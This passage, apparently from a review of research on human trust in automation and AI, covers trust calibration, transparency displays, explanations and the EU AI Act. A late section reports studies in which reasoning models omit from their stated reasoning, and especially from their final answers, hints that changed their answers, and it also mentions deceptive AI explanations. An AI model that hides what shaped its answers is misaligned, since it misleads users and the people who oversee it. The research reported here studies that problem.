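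*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, estimates a related link, between general trust in AI and intended reliance. The coefficient was 0.227, but it fell to 0.053 once the analysis accounted for people's evaluations of the advice itself. General trust therefore added little to the prediction of intended reliance beyond those evaluations. These results concern intentions, however, and the loop allows for people to act differently from how they intend.

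A weak correlation between trust and reliance across people can also hide a strong effect within each person. Suppose one operator rates her trust at 0.6 and her self-confidence at 0.5, and another rates them at 0.8 and 0.9. If both use the automation only when their trust exceeds their self-confidence, the first uses it and the second does not, although the second trusts it more. A fall in trust to below 0.5 could still make the first operator switch to manual control.

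### Perceived risk

Because perceived risk enters the loop alongside trust, raising the stakes could change reliance even if trust stays the same. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides evidence on stakes and reliance from five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, chosen so that the AI adviser would almost always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

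In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know." The table shows the results for people who had access to the AI.

| Experiment | Measure | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, stakes explained once | Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 | 4.93 |
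| | Correct answers | 10% | 17% |
| | "I don't know" | 1% | 2% |
| Advice on request, reminder with each question | Requests for advice, out of six | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| | Correct answers | 11% | 16% |
| | "I don't know" | 2% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | Correct answers | 7% | 14% |
| | "I don't know" | 1% | 7% |

With money at stake, people asked for less advice and gave more correct answers. Since the advice was the same in both groups, people must have used it differently. But the effect was modest. In the first of these experiments, people with both the AI and the incentive lost about six cents per question on average, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. Without the AI, people facing the same incentive declined 21% of the questions and got 33% right.

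Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust, so the financial incentive may have made people think harder about the AI and trust it less, or it may have made them more careful with advice they trusted as much as before. Average confidence in their own answers was 75.9 out of 100 without the incentive and 73.5 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This slightly favours the explanation that trust stayed the same, but confidence in an answer is not the same as trust in the adviser. The benefit also depended on the advice being bad, because the same caution could have made people less accurate with a good adviser.

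Risk might also change how strongly trust affects behaviour, as it seemed to in Chancey's high-risk group. *Trustworthy FinAInce* found that, for financial advice, the factors that predicted trust and those that predicted intended reliance did not differ significantly with the stakes of the decision. The two results may be compatible, because stating an intention about advice has no immediate consequences, whereas Chancey's participants had to respond to alarms while doing another task.

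### A model with separate rules for good and bad performance

Lee and Moray's equation uses the same coefficients whether performance is improving or deteriorating. Yet people often describe trust as quick to lose and slow to gain. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, therefore let trust follow different rules when a system does better or worse than expected. Away from the ends of the trust scale, their equation is

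T(k + 1) = A T(k) + B P(k) + G

P measures recent performance relative to an expectation based on the session so far. A, B and G take one set of values when P is negative and another when it is zero or positive.

To estimate these values, Williams and colleagues had 51 people supervise simulated robots searching a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. The participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably, and they did subtraction problems at the same time. They reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The researchers fitted the models to one session and tested them on the next. As Lee and Moray had found, adding an earlier value of trust made little difference.

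Williams and colleagues sorted the supervisors into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", with trust that adjusted at similar speeds in both directions. Another 33% were "pessimistic", with trust that fell faster than it rose, as in the familiar saying. In the equation for this group, half of an adjustment takes about 57 time steps when performance is below expectation and about 231 when it is above. The remaining 8%, or about four people, were "optimistic", with trust that rose faster than it fell.

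Fitting a separate model to each group gave a smaller worst-case error than fitting one model to everybody. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the group models also had a smaller worst-case error than models fitted to each person, apparently because some people responded differently in the second session. A person's pattern in one session therefore may not predict their pattern in the next.

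The pessimistic group's coefficients are also odd, because B is negative in both sets of values. Trust in this group heads towards a higher level when the search is going better than expected, but within that range, the equation predicts lower trust the faster the robots find survivors. Williams and colleagues want future robots to estimate a supervisor's trust and guide it towards an appropriate level. A robot that used these coefficients would predict that an especially successful stretch of searching would lower its supervisor's trust.

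## Design guidelines for trustable automation

Lee and See recommend showing people what the automation can do and letting them adjust their own trust. This is simpler than having the machine guide its user's trust, which would require it to estimate that trust first. They expect that no automation will be completely reliable, because designers make mistakes, maintenance goes wrong and conditions vary in ways nobody planned for. Designers should therefore aim for trustable automation, whose capability people can judge correctly.

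### Sixteen guidelines

Lee and See list 16 guidelines in three groups. They do not link each guideline to a part of their model, but most of the connections are fairly clear.

| Group | Guideline | Part of the model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Make automation trustable | Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust | Calibration |
| | Show the automation's past performance | Performance |
| | Show how it works through intermediate results that operators can understand | Process |
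| | Simplify its algorithms and operation | Process |
| | Show its purpose, design basis and range of uses in terms of the users' goals | Purpose |
| | Train operators in its expected reliability, mechanisms and intended use | All three bases |
| | Check carefully what happens if it seems human | Analogical and affective processes |
| Relate context to capability | Reveal the context and help operators judge which situations suit the automation | Process, temporal specificity |
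| | Show how past performance depended on the situation | Performance, specificity |
| | Consider whether trust is relevant, and give automation the final say in some urgent decisions | The link from intention to reliance |
| | Evaluate trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity | Appropriateness of trust |
| | Train operators in how situations affect capability | Specificity |
| Consider culture and organisation | Consider what people learn about the automation indirectly, through their organisation | Reputation and gossip |
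| | Allow for individual and cultural differences in evaluations | Readiness to trust, culture |
| | Use training to address cultural expectations that could cause misuse or disuse | Culture |
| | Take gossip into account in training and retraining | Reputation and gossip |

The first guideline is the most important because it determines what counts as success for the others. Suppose a company adds a record of past performance to a product, and customers then trust the product less. If the product is poor, the record has worked, but a company that wanted only greater trust would probably remove it.

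Lee and See suggest that automation show its intermediate results, which are the things it works out on the way to a decision. For example, a car with adaptive cruise control could show a symbol for each vehicle it has detected. A driver who sees a stopped lorry ahead but no symbol for it can then brake without waiting to find out whether the car will. Lee and See also suggest simplifying the algorithms, even though a simpler system may be less capable.

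Unlike the other guidelines, giving automation the final say takes the choice away from the operator. The reason for doing so is that, in the model, people may trust automation and intend to use it but run out of time. If a car can avoid a crash only by braking within half a second, no display will help the driver decide whether to rely on it.

Lee and See call their guidance "tentative", and the third group of guidelines has the least evidence behind it. They extrapolated it from a little research on automation and a lot on organisations and trust between people. The guideline on gossip has some direct support from the alarm experiment in which a rumour about false alarms changed how people responded. Lee and See had mainly questions about teams. People who share control of automation also need to judge whether their colleagues trust it appropriately, which Lee and See call "meta trust",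 but they knew of no research on how trust develops in such groups.

### Why greater trust is the wrong target

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which more informative advice made people follow an AI more often, whether or not the AI was right. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice. Others also saw separate advice based on each type of data, an explanation, or both. The experimenters set the AI to be right in 75% of trials.

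| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanation added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Relied on it appropriately, over all trials | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the additions, people became no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed the AI more, which improved the result in the bottom row because the AI was usually right. If the percentages in the first two rows stayed the same with an AI that was right only 40% of the time, the additions would reduce appropriate reliance from 53.4% to 52.2%. They would reduce it with any AI that was right less than about 47% of the time.

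Anyone who had followed the AI every time would have scored 75%, so greater trust was an improvement on average, and the result does not show that these participants trusted the AI too much. It does show why designers should look at right and wrong advice separately. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which neutral explanations led people to follow an AI's predictions more often without making them more accurate.

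### Showing pilots an aid's confidence

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, or suddenly lose lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and deal with icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its advice.

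Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it was not working. This is good evidence for showing users how an aid's capability varies, because the participants were experienced and the researchers measured a serious outcome. In the model's terms, the updates could make pilots' trust more temporally specific, whereas pilots cannot tell from a single reliability figure which advice to doubt.

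Lee and See had some earlier evidence for this kind of display. In 1996 Montgomery and Sorkin used brightness to show how reliable different sources of information were, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, in a test with visual puzzles, people recovered from 37.5% of an AI's errors when they saw its predicted probabilities, but from only 16.2% when they saw explanations written by a language model. But the probabilities did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy.

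A confidence score is a system's estimate of its own performance, so it is less direct evidence of that performance than a record of what the system got right. If the score is high when the system is wrong, displaying it may make a pilot more likely to follow the system.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of telling people how well an AI performs. They asked 272 US adults to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and job. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people to earn a bonus, and learned after each decision whether it was right. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

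The study compared five groups. The first had no AI, and the second saw only the AI's predictions. The third saw the predictions and was also told at the start that the AI was 80% accurate. The fourth saw the AI's confidence in each prediction. The fifth saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people. To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort people into subgroups.

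Behzad and colleagues also chose the AI's eight errors carefully. In four of them, the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were below 80%, which gave participants a reason for doubt. In the other four, both figures were above 80% and therefore misleading. The last two columns of the table compare the odds that people followed the AI's wrong predictions with the odds for those who saw only the prediction. (Odds are the chance of following the AI divided by the chance of not following it.)

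| Help from the AI | Correct decisions | Odds when the AI was wrong and the figures were misleading | Odds when the AI was wrong and the figures gave reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| With accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. They were also slightly more accurate on average than the AI alone, by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, which fits Lee and See's claim that appropriate trust can make a person and automation together perform better than either alone.

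People who were told the AI's overall accuracy followed it more often than those who saw only its predictions, but their decisions were correct hardly any more often. Knowing the accuracy seems to have increased their trust without helping them decide when to trust the AI.

The same team later presented the study to doctors in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026). They write that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing performance on similar past cases did. Both statements match the original results, but confidence scores helped at least as much as showing performance on similar cases. The study is also indirect evidence about doctors, because its participants were members of the public predicting incomes.

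In the original figures, when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw information about similar cases were significantly more likely to follow it than people who saw only its prediction. This does not support Gurney and colleagues' claim that the information was especially valuable in such cases. People who saw it may have been misled less than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant. Gurney and colleagues also suggest that people learn to calibrate their trust through exposure rather than explanation, because participants made better decisions without reporting better understanding. But every group had the same number of cases and the same feedback, so differences in exposure cannot explain why some groups did better.

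Other experiments suggest when each kind of information is useful. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with the help of an AI. A poor AI made them less accurate than they were on their own, but their accuracy recovered once they knew how poor it was. An AI's overall accuracy is therefore worth stating when people expect too much of it. In the income study, even complete trust in the AI would have gained people little, because an AI with 80% accuracy was only slightly better than the 78% they achieved without help. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Their 225 participants judged reviews, satellite images or birds, and the descriptions could improve people's accuracy when working with the AI.

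### A display of cruise control's limits

Drivers can predict a failure better if they see what the automation is doing as it approaches a limit. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) tested this idea with 24 drivers in a simulator. The cruise control kept the car 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead but could use only about a third of the car's braking power.

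Half the drivers had a small dashboard screen that showed a yellow shape. The shape moved down as the gap to the vehicle ahead shortened, widened as the car closed in faster, and grew taller as a collision came nearer. It was a triangle when the car was closing in or keeping pace, and a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the point at which the cruise control could not brake any harder.

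Each person drove for 20 minutes in each of four conditions, with and without cruise control available in both rain and heavy traffic. In the traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display responded faster and more often to these failures and had no collisions, while the others had five. Drivers with the display were also more likely to take over before the hardest braking, making eight of the ten such interventions in traffic.

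Seppelt and Lee tested whether the display distracted drivers by having them listen to messages about restaurants and answer questions while driving. In the rain drives, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were about as accurate. The difference in response time was similar in the traffic drives but not quite statistically significant.

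The display did not improve drivers' responses when rain made the cruise control fail. The rain blocked the radar for a few seconds at a time, so the car lost track of the vehicle ahead and might speed up. The shape on the display faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier and froze whenever the radar failed, but the fading made the freezing harder to notice. Drivers also tended to switch off the cruise control in rain, which left few failures to study. The display therefore helped drivers with a limit they could connect with the movement of the vehicle ahead, but not with uncertainty about the sensor itself.

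This is encouraging but limited evidence for showing process and context together. The cruise control failed up to 44 times in a drive, far more than a real one would. The statistical test also treated the five collisions as independent, which they would not be if one careless driver had several. Seppelt and Lee measured reliance and braking rather than trust, so the experiment cannot show that the display worked by changing trust.

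They suggest that informing drivers may be more effective than warning them, but they compared their display with no display. A report for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, found that drivers could take over effectively after a warning that cruise control had reached its braking limit. With four types of warning, they came no closer to a collision than drivers without cruise control, although one combination of signals slowed their braking. Still, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) reports that continuous feedback can encourage drivers to act before a warning is necessary, if it does not demand too much of their eyes and attention.

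### Transparency in three levels

In their 2014 report *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory combined purpose, process and performance with a theory of situation awareness. Their model divides what a software agent should show into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current actions and plans, Level 2 covers its reasoning, and Level 3 covers its predictions and how uncertain they are.

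Level 1 includes purpose, process and current performance, while Level 3 includes the record of past performance along with predictions, so the levels do not correspond one to one with Lee and See's bases. The model also adds what the agent expects to happen next, which Lee and See's guidelines mention only indirectly.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Everyone completed eight missions with Level 1 information, eight with Levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first plan was wrong because the agent lacked information the participant had, such as the commander's intentions.

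Participants chose better plans and trusted the agent more when it was more transparent. Their workload and response time did not increase, although earlier studies had found that transparency made people slower and their work harder. The better choices support the model more strongly than the higher trust ratings do, because trust could have risen even if participants had accepted more bad plans.

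Extra information can also do harm. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people guide a convoy of three vehicles with an agent that suggested route changes and was right 66% of the time. People who saw the agent's reasons made better decisions and accepted fewer bad suggestions than people who saw none. A third group, which saw still more about the reasoning, performed worse and accepted more bad suggestions. Designers therefore cannot assume that a display with all three levels will work better than one with fewer. Lee and See had made the related point that the amount of information should suit the time people have to decide.

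### A specification for a chest X-ray tool

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. The numbers here are invented. In a trial at the hospital, 100 of 2,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. The tool flags 90 of those 100 and 95 of the other 1,900.

The tool's overall accuracy is 94.75%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 95%. A radiologist needs more specific information:

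| Basis | What the tool should show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | "Of 185 flagged X-rays at this hospital, 90 showed a collapsed lung. Of 1,815 others, 10 did." | Ask radiologists how many of the next 100 flags will be right. Good estimates will be close to 49. |
| Performance in context | "On X-rays taken at the bedside, the tool found 32 of 40 collapsed lungs. On others, it found 58 of 60." | See whether radiologists with this information catch more of the cases that the tool misses at the bedside. |
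| Process | An outline of the suspected lung edge, with the note "This tool does not use earlier X-rays or patient notes." | See whether radiologists reject more wrong flags without also rejecting more right ones. |
| Purpose | "This tool helps radiologists read urgent adult X-rays first. Do not use it for children or to rule out a collapsed lung." | Give staff a child's X-ray, and an unflagged X-ray of a breathless adult, and see whether they rely on the tool. |

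The tool should show the figures for bedside X-rays when the radiologist is looking at one, because a table in a manual will not help her with that case. She could check the outline by looking for the lung edge herself. Many medical tools instead highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) object in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that this does not let a physician verify the prediction.

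The purpose line covers only fit, one of the two meanings of purpose in Lee and See's model. To cover the other, the hospital could tell staff how the maker profits from the tool. If the maker also sells follow-up scans, for example, radiologists might reasonably wonder why the tool flags so many healthy patients.

All four tests depend on knowing which X-rays really show a collapsed lung. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports how much results can change with the reference standard. Its 51 participants relied on an AI appropriately in 50.9% of trials by one standard, and in 66.4% by an independent radiologist standard limited to 27 unambiguous images. Under the radiologist standard, participants accepted a wrong AI answer in only 7.8% of trials, and in each of those trials the AI had missed a real abnormality. The AI raised no false alarms on the 27 images,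 so the study could not show whether people would have accepted one. The hospital's test set should therefore include both missed abnormalities and false alarms.

The hospital should also ask radiologists for a diagnosis before and after they see the AI's answer. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a radiologist who agrees with the tool has relied on it or reached the same conclusion alone. Campagner et al. (2026) used a framework for measuring calibrated trust to analyse four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. They found that measuring the AI's influence on decisions revealed patterns that ordinary measures of reliance missed.

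### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of the same information. The X-ray tool would probably count as a high-risk system, because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give its users, here the hospital, instructions that state its intended purpose and accuracy. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

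These duties correspond well to purpose and performance, and partly to Lee and See's guidelines on context. The Act's requirements on process are looser, because providers must give users information that helps them interpret the output but need not show intermediate results for each case.

Under Article 14, on human oversight, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The requirement covers only overreliance, one of the two errors in Lee and See's account. Radiologists can also reject correct advice, and a general reminder about bias would not show them which X-rays the tool is likely to misread.

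The provider could state the tool's accuracy in the instructions without showing a radiologist anything about the X-ray in front of her. The income study suggests that an overall accuracy figure would do little to improve her decisions. Lee and See also recommend measuring whether users' trust matches the tool's capability, but the articles do not require the provider to do this for radiologists.

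Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for medical devices.

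## Process-based trust when the system is machine-learned

The hospital can state its X-ray tool's record and purpose in a few lines, but the tool's process is much harder to describe if it is a neural network. Lee and See expected operators to trust automation if its algorithms "can be understood and seem capable" of achieving the operators' goals in the current situation. A driver can learn cruise control's rule about stationary objects, but the designers of a neural network do not write rules of this kind. They choose its structure, its data and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of connections until the outputs fit the data. The designers know the network's inputs and outputs, but they may not know which features of the inputs it responds to.

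Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example of this danger in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had put patients with asthma straight into intensive care, where they did well. Sending such patients home could have killed them. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, because they could not tell what else the network had learned. Its accuracy on the test data could not reveal such errors, because the asthma patients in that data had also received intensive care.

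### Faithful and usable information

Information can support trust in a learned system's process only if it is faithful, meaning it accurately describes how the system produces its outputs, and usable, meaning people can judge from it whether the method suits the case in front of them.

A radiologist could do nothing with a printout of every connection in the X-ray tool's network, even though it would be faithful. A clear paragraph about the edge of the lung would be easier to use, but it would mislead her if the network had responded to a chest tube instead. Doctors insert these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so a network could score well by finding tubes and still miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that an explanation also has to be accurate, and that most explanation methods make a system seem more interpretable than it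 is.

### Feature attributions and examples

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. For a job applicant, it might be a bar chart showing that good grades raised the suitability score and weak English lowered it. For an image, it is usually a heatmap. One way to make a heatmap is to cover a small square of the image, record how much the network's score changes, and repeat across the whole image.

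Such a heatmap is faithful only in that it records how the score changes when part of the image is removed. It doesn't show which feature in that part affected the score. If the bright area lies where a chest tube crosses the edge of the lung, the radiologist cannot tell which of the two mattered. She can reject an output if the bright area is in an irrelevant corner, but a bright area in the right place is weak evidence that the network used the right feature.

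In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people use attributions to find errors. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bars for five features, including work experience, final grade and English skills.

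The researchers had put the same errors in the bars as in the scores. In one case, the bars counted an applicant's final grade strongly against her although her CV showed that it was above average, so anyone who compared the two could see the algorithm's mistake. People who saw the bars felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, versus 2.58), but they stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. The bars made little difference when the scores were accurate.

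This result counts against explanations, because the bars were designed to match the algorithm's errors and the evidence against them was on the same page. But it came from an exploratory analysis, and Hunsicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people may take being given an explanation as evidence that a system is trustworthy, or may feel that they understand the system and stop checking.

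A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output, such as a higher income that would turn a refused loan into an approved one. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations that give a single value with ones that give a range. Only the ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than a control group, and this effect vanished when the researchers hid key features. The result doesn't establish that ranges helped people judge the AI's method.

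Explanations by example show past cases that resemble the present one. Their faithfulness depends on how the software chooses them. If it picks X-rays that a person would find similar, the network may not treat them as similar. If it picks X-rays that the network represents in similar ways, the radiologist still has to guess what they have in common, which might be the chest tube. She can, however, learn how often the tool was right on those earlier X-rays, which is useful information about its performance but not its process.

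### Confidence scores and written explanations

A confidence score can accurately show a number the network computed, but it gives no information about the method. For example, an X-ray tool trained only on images of adults might report 95% confidence for a child's X-ray, and the radiologist could not tell from the score that the method was unsuitable.

Written explanations from a language model can give much more detail, such as naming the lung edge, describing its position and drawing a conclusion in a radiologist's vocabulary. But training rewards these explanations for being plausible or for pleasing readers, and neither ensures that they describe the computation behind the answer.

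*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes three experiments on both kinds of help. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation as either text or a heatmap. They could revise their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence changed only after the explanation, when it rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

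In the second experiment, people corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors with written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. This gap is uncertain because each group had only 20 people, and the differences in error recovery across the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so the format may not have caused the gap.

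In the third experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers had picked questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| Help in addition to the AI's answer | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
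| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's written explanations worked best, and people who read them were more accurate than the AI alone. Their overall accuracy was also significantly higher than that of each of the other groups. The probabilities helped little, partly because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

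The kind of task probably explains much of the contrast. A logic question and its explanation are both written in words, so a student can check each step of the argument against the question. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to turn the words back into shapes. The experiments also differed in their AI systems and in the quality of the explanations, so they cannot show how much of the contrast is due to the task.

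A model's written explanation can be valuable even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, but only to people who can check the argument themselves. A student who finds a flaw in the argument can judge the answer without knowing what happened inside the model. A patient who asks a chatbot about her medicine often cannot check the argument, so her trust depends on whether she finds the explanation convincing.

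### Reasoning that users can read

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. This text looks like the best process information so far, because the model produces it on the way to the answer rather than as a justification afterwards. Researchers have tested its faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

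Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with hints of several kinds, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. This table covers the 10,276 switches that followed the five kinds of hint written as text.

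| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Across all these cases, 69.7% of the chains of reasoning acknowledged the hint, and the rest left out something that had apparently changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. The low figure for earlier conversations may be partly an artefact, because that hint changed only about 11% of answers and some of those changes could have been due to chance, leaving no influence to acknowledge.

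Chen and colleagues had earlier found much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. The standard greatly affects the rate. A second method, which first searched for key phrases, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning. Reasoning can easily mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

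Final answers may be even less faithful than the chains of reasoning behind them. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A person who reads only the final answer, including any justification in it, therefore usually won't learn about the hint.

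*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, since the steps in an incomplete account may still have contributed to the answer. In its tests, models also answered the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of reasoning mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for the two others. Some omissions are therefore due to chance rather than a fixed inability to report the influence. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it does little to help a user who reads one chain of reasoning and can't know what another 15 would have contained.

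A model's stated reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete. Suppose an irrelevant cue influences 20% of a model's answers, and the reasoning reveals this influence in 70% of those cases and never indicates it falsely. If a user finds no sign of such influence in the reasoning, the chance that a cue influenced the answer falls from 20% to 7%. If the reasoning reveals only 25% of such cases, the chance falls only to 16%. The user would need to know which rate applies to her model and her kind of question. Young's models date from 2025 and early 2026, so their rates may not hold for newer ones.

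Visible reasoning is also only moderately usable because it is long. In Young's experiment, the median length of a reasoning chain for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model, or very roughly 600 to 2,900 words. Few people who want a quick answer will read that much to check it.

### What explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People given an AI's advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people given the same kind of advice without an explanation by only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

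Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Explanations can help a lot on some tasks, such as the logic questions, even when the average gain is small, but a designer cannot assume that adding one will improve decisions.

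Explainability is also only weakly linked to trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. They call this moderate, but it corresponds to only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied widely between studies, and most of the systems were not generative AI. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explanations, also found mixed results. Heatmaps increased trust in some complex visual tasks, while in other studies explanations slowed people down or increased their mental effort.

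Explanations can raise trust without making it more appropriate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points among people given overall advice and 3.8 points among those given separate advice, but again did not measurably help either group tell right advice from wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people given explanations felt they understood the AI better, trusted it more and relied on it too much. People with more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but also more likely to abandon their own right answer when the AI was wrong.

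One possible reason is that people respond more to being given an explanation than to what it says. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence. The idea goes back to a study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to jump a photocopier queue. When the favour was small, 94% of people agreed if they heard a real reason, 93% if the "reason" was only that the person had to make copies, and 60% if they heard no reason.

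Something similar seems to happen with software. In a laboratory experiment with a nutrition recommender, 30 people received a real explanation, an empty one or none, and the empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With around ten people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. People do pay some attention to an explanation's content. When 589 people judged news headlines with help from an AI, its deceptive explanations were more persuasive than its honest ones, but people found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid. A deceptive explanation with valid logic may therefore be more dangerous than an empty one.

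### A simpler system that people can judge

Simplifying algorithms, as Lee and See advised, can make automation more trustable but less trustworthy, by which they meant less efficient and reliable. They noted that the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. They suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be the better choice, because people would know when to rely on it. They left open how often this happens and whether training and better displays could reduce the trade-off.

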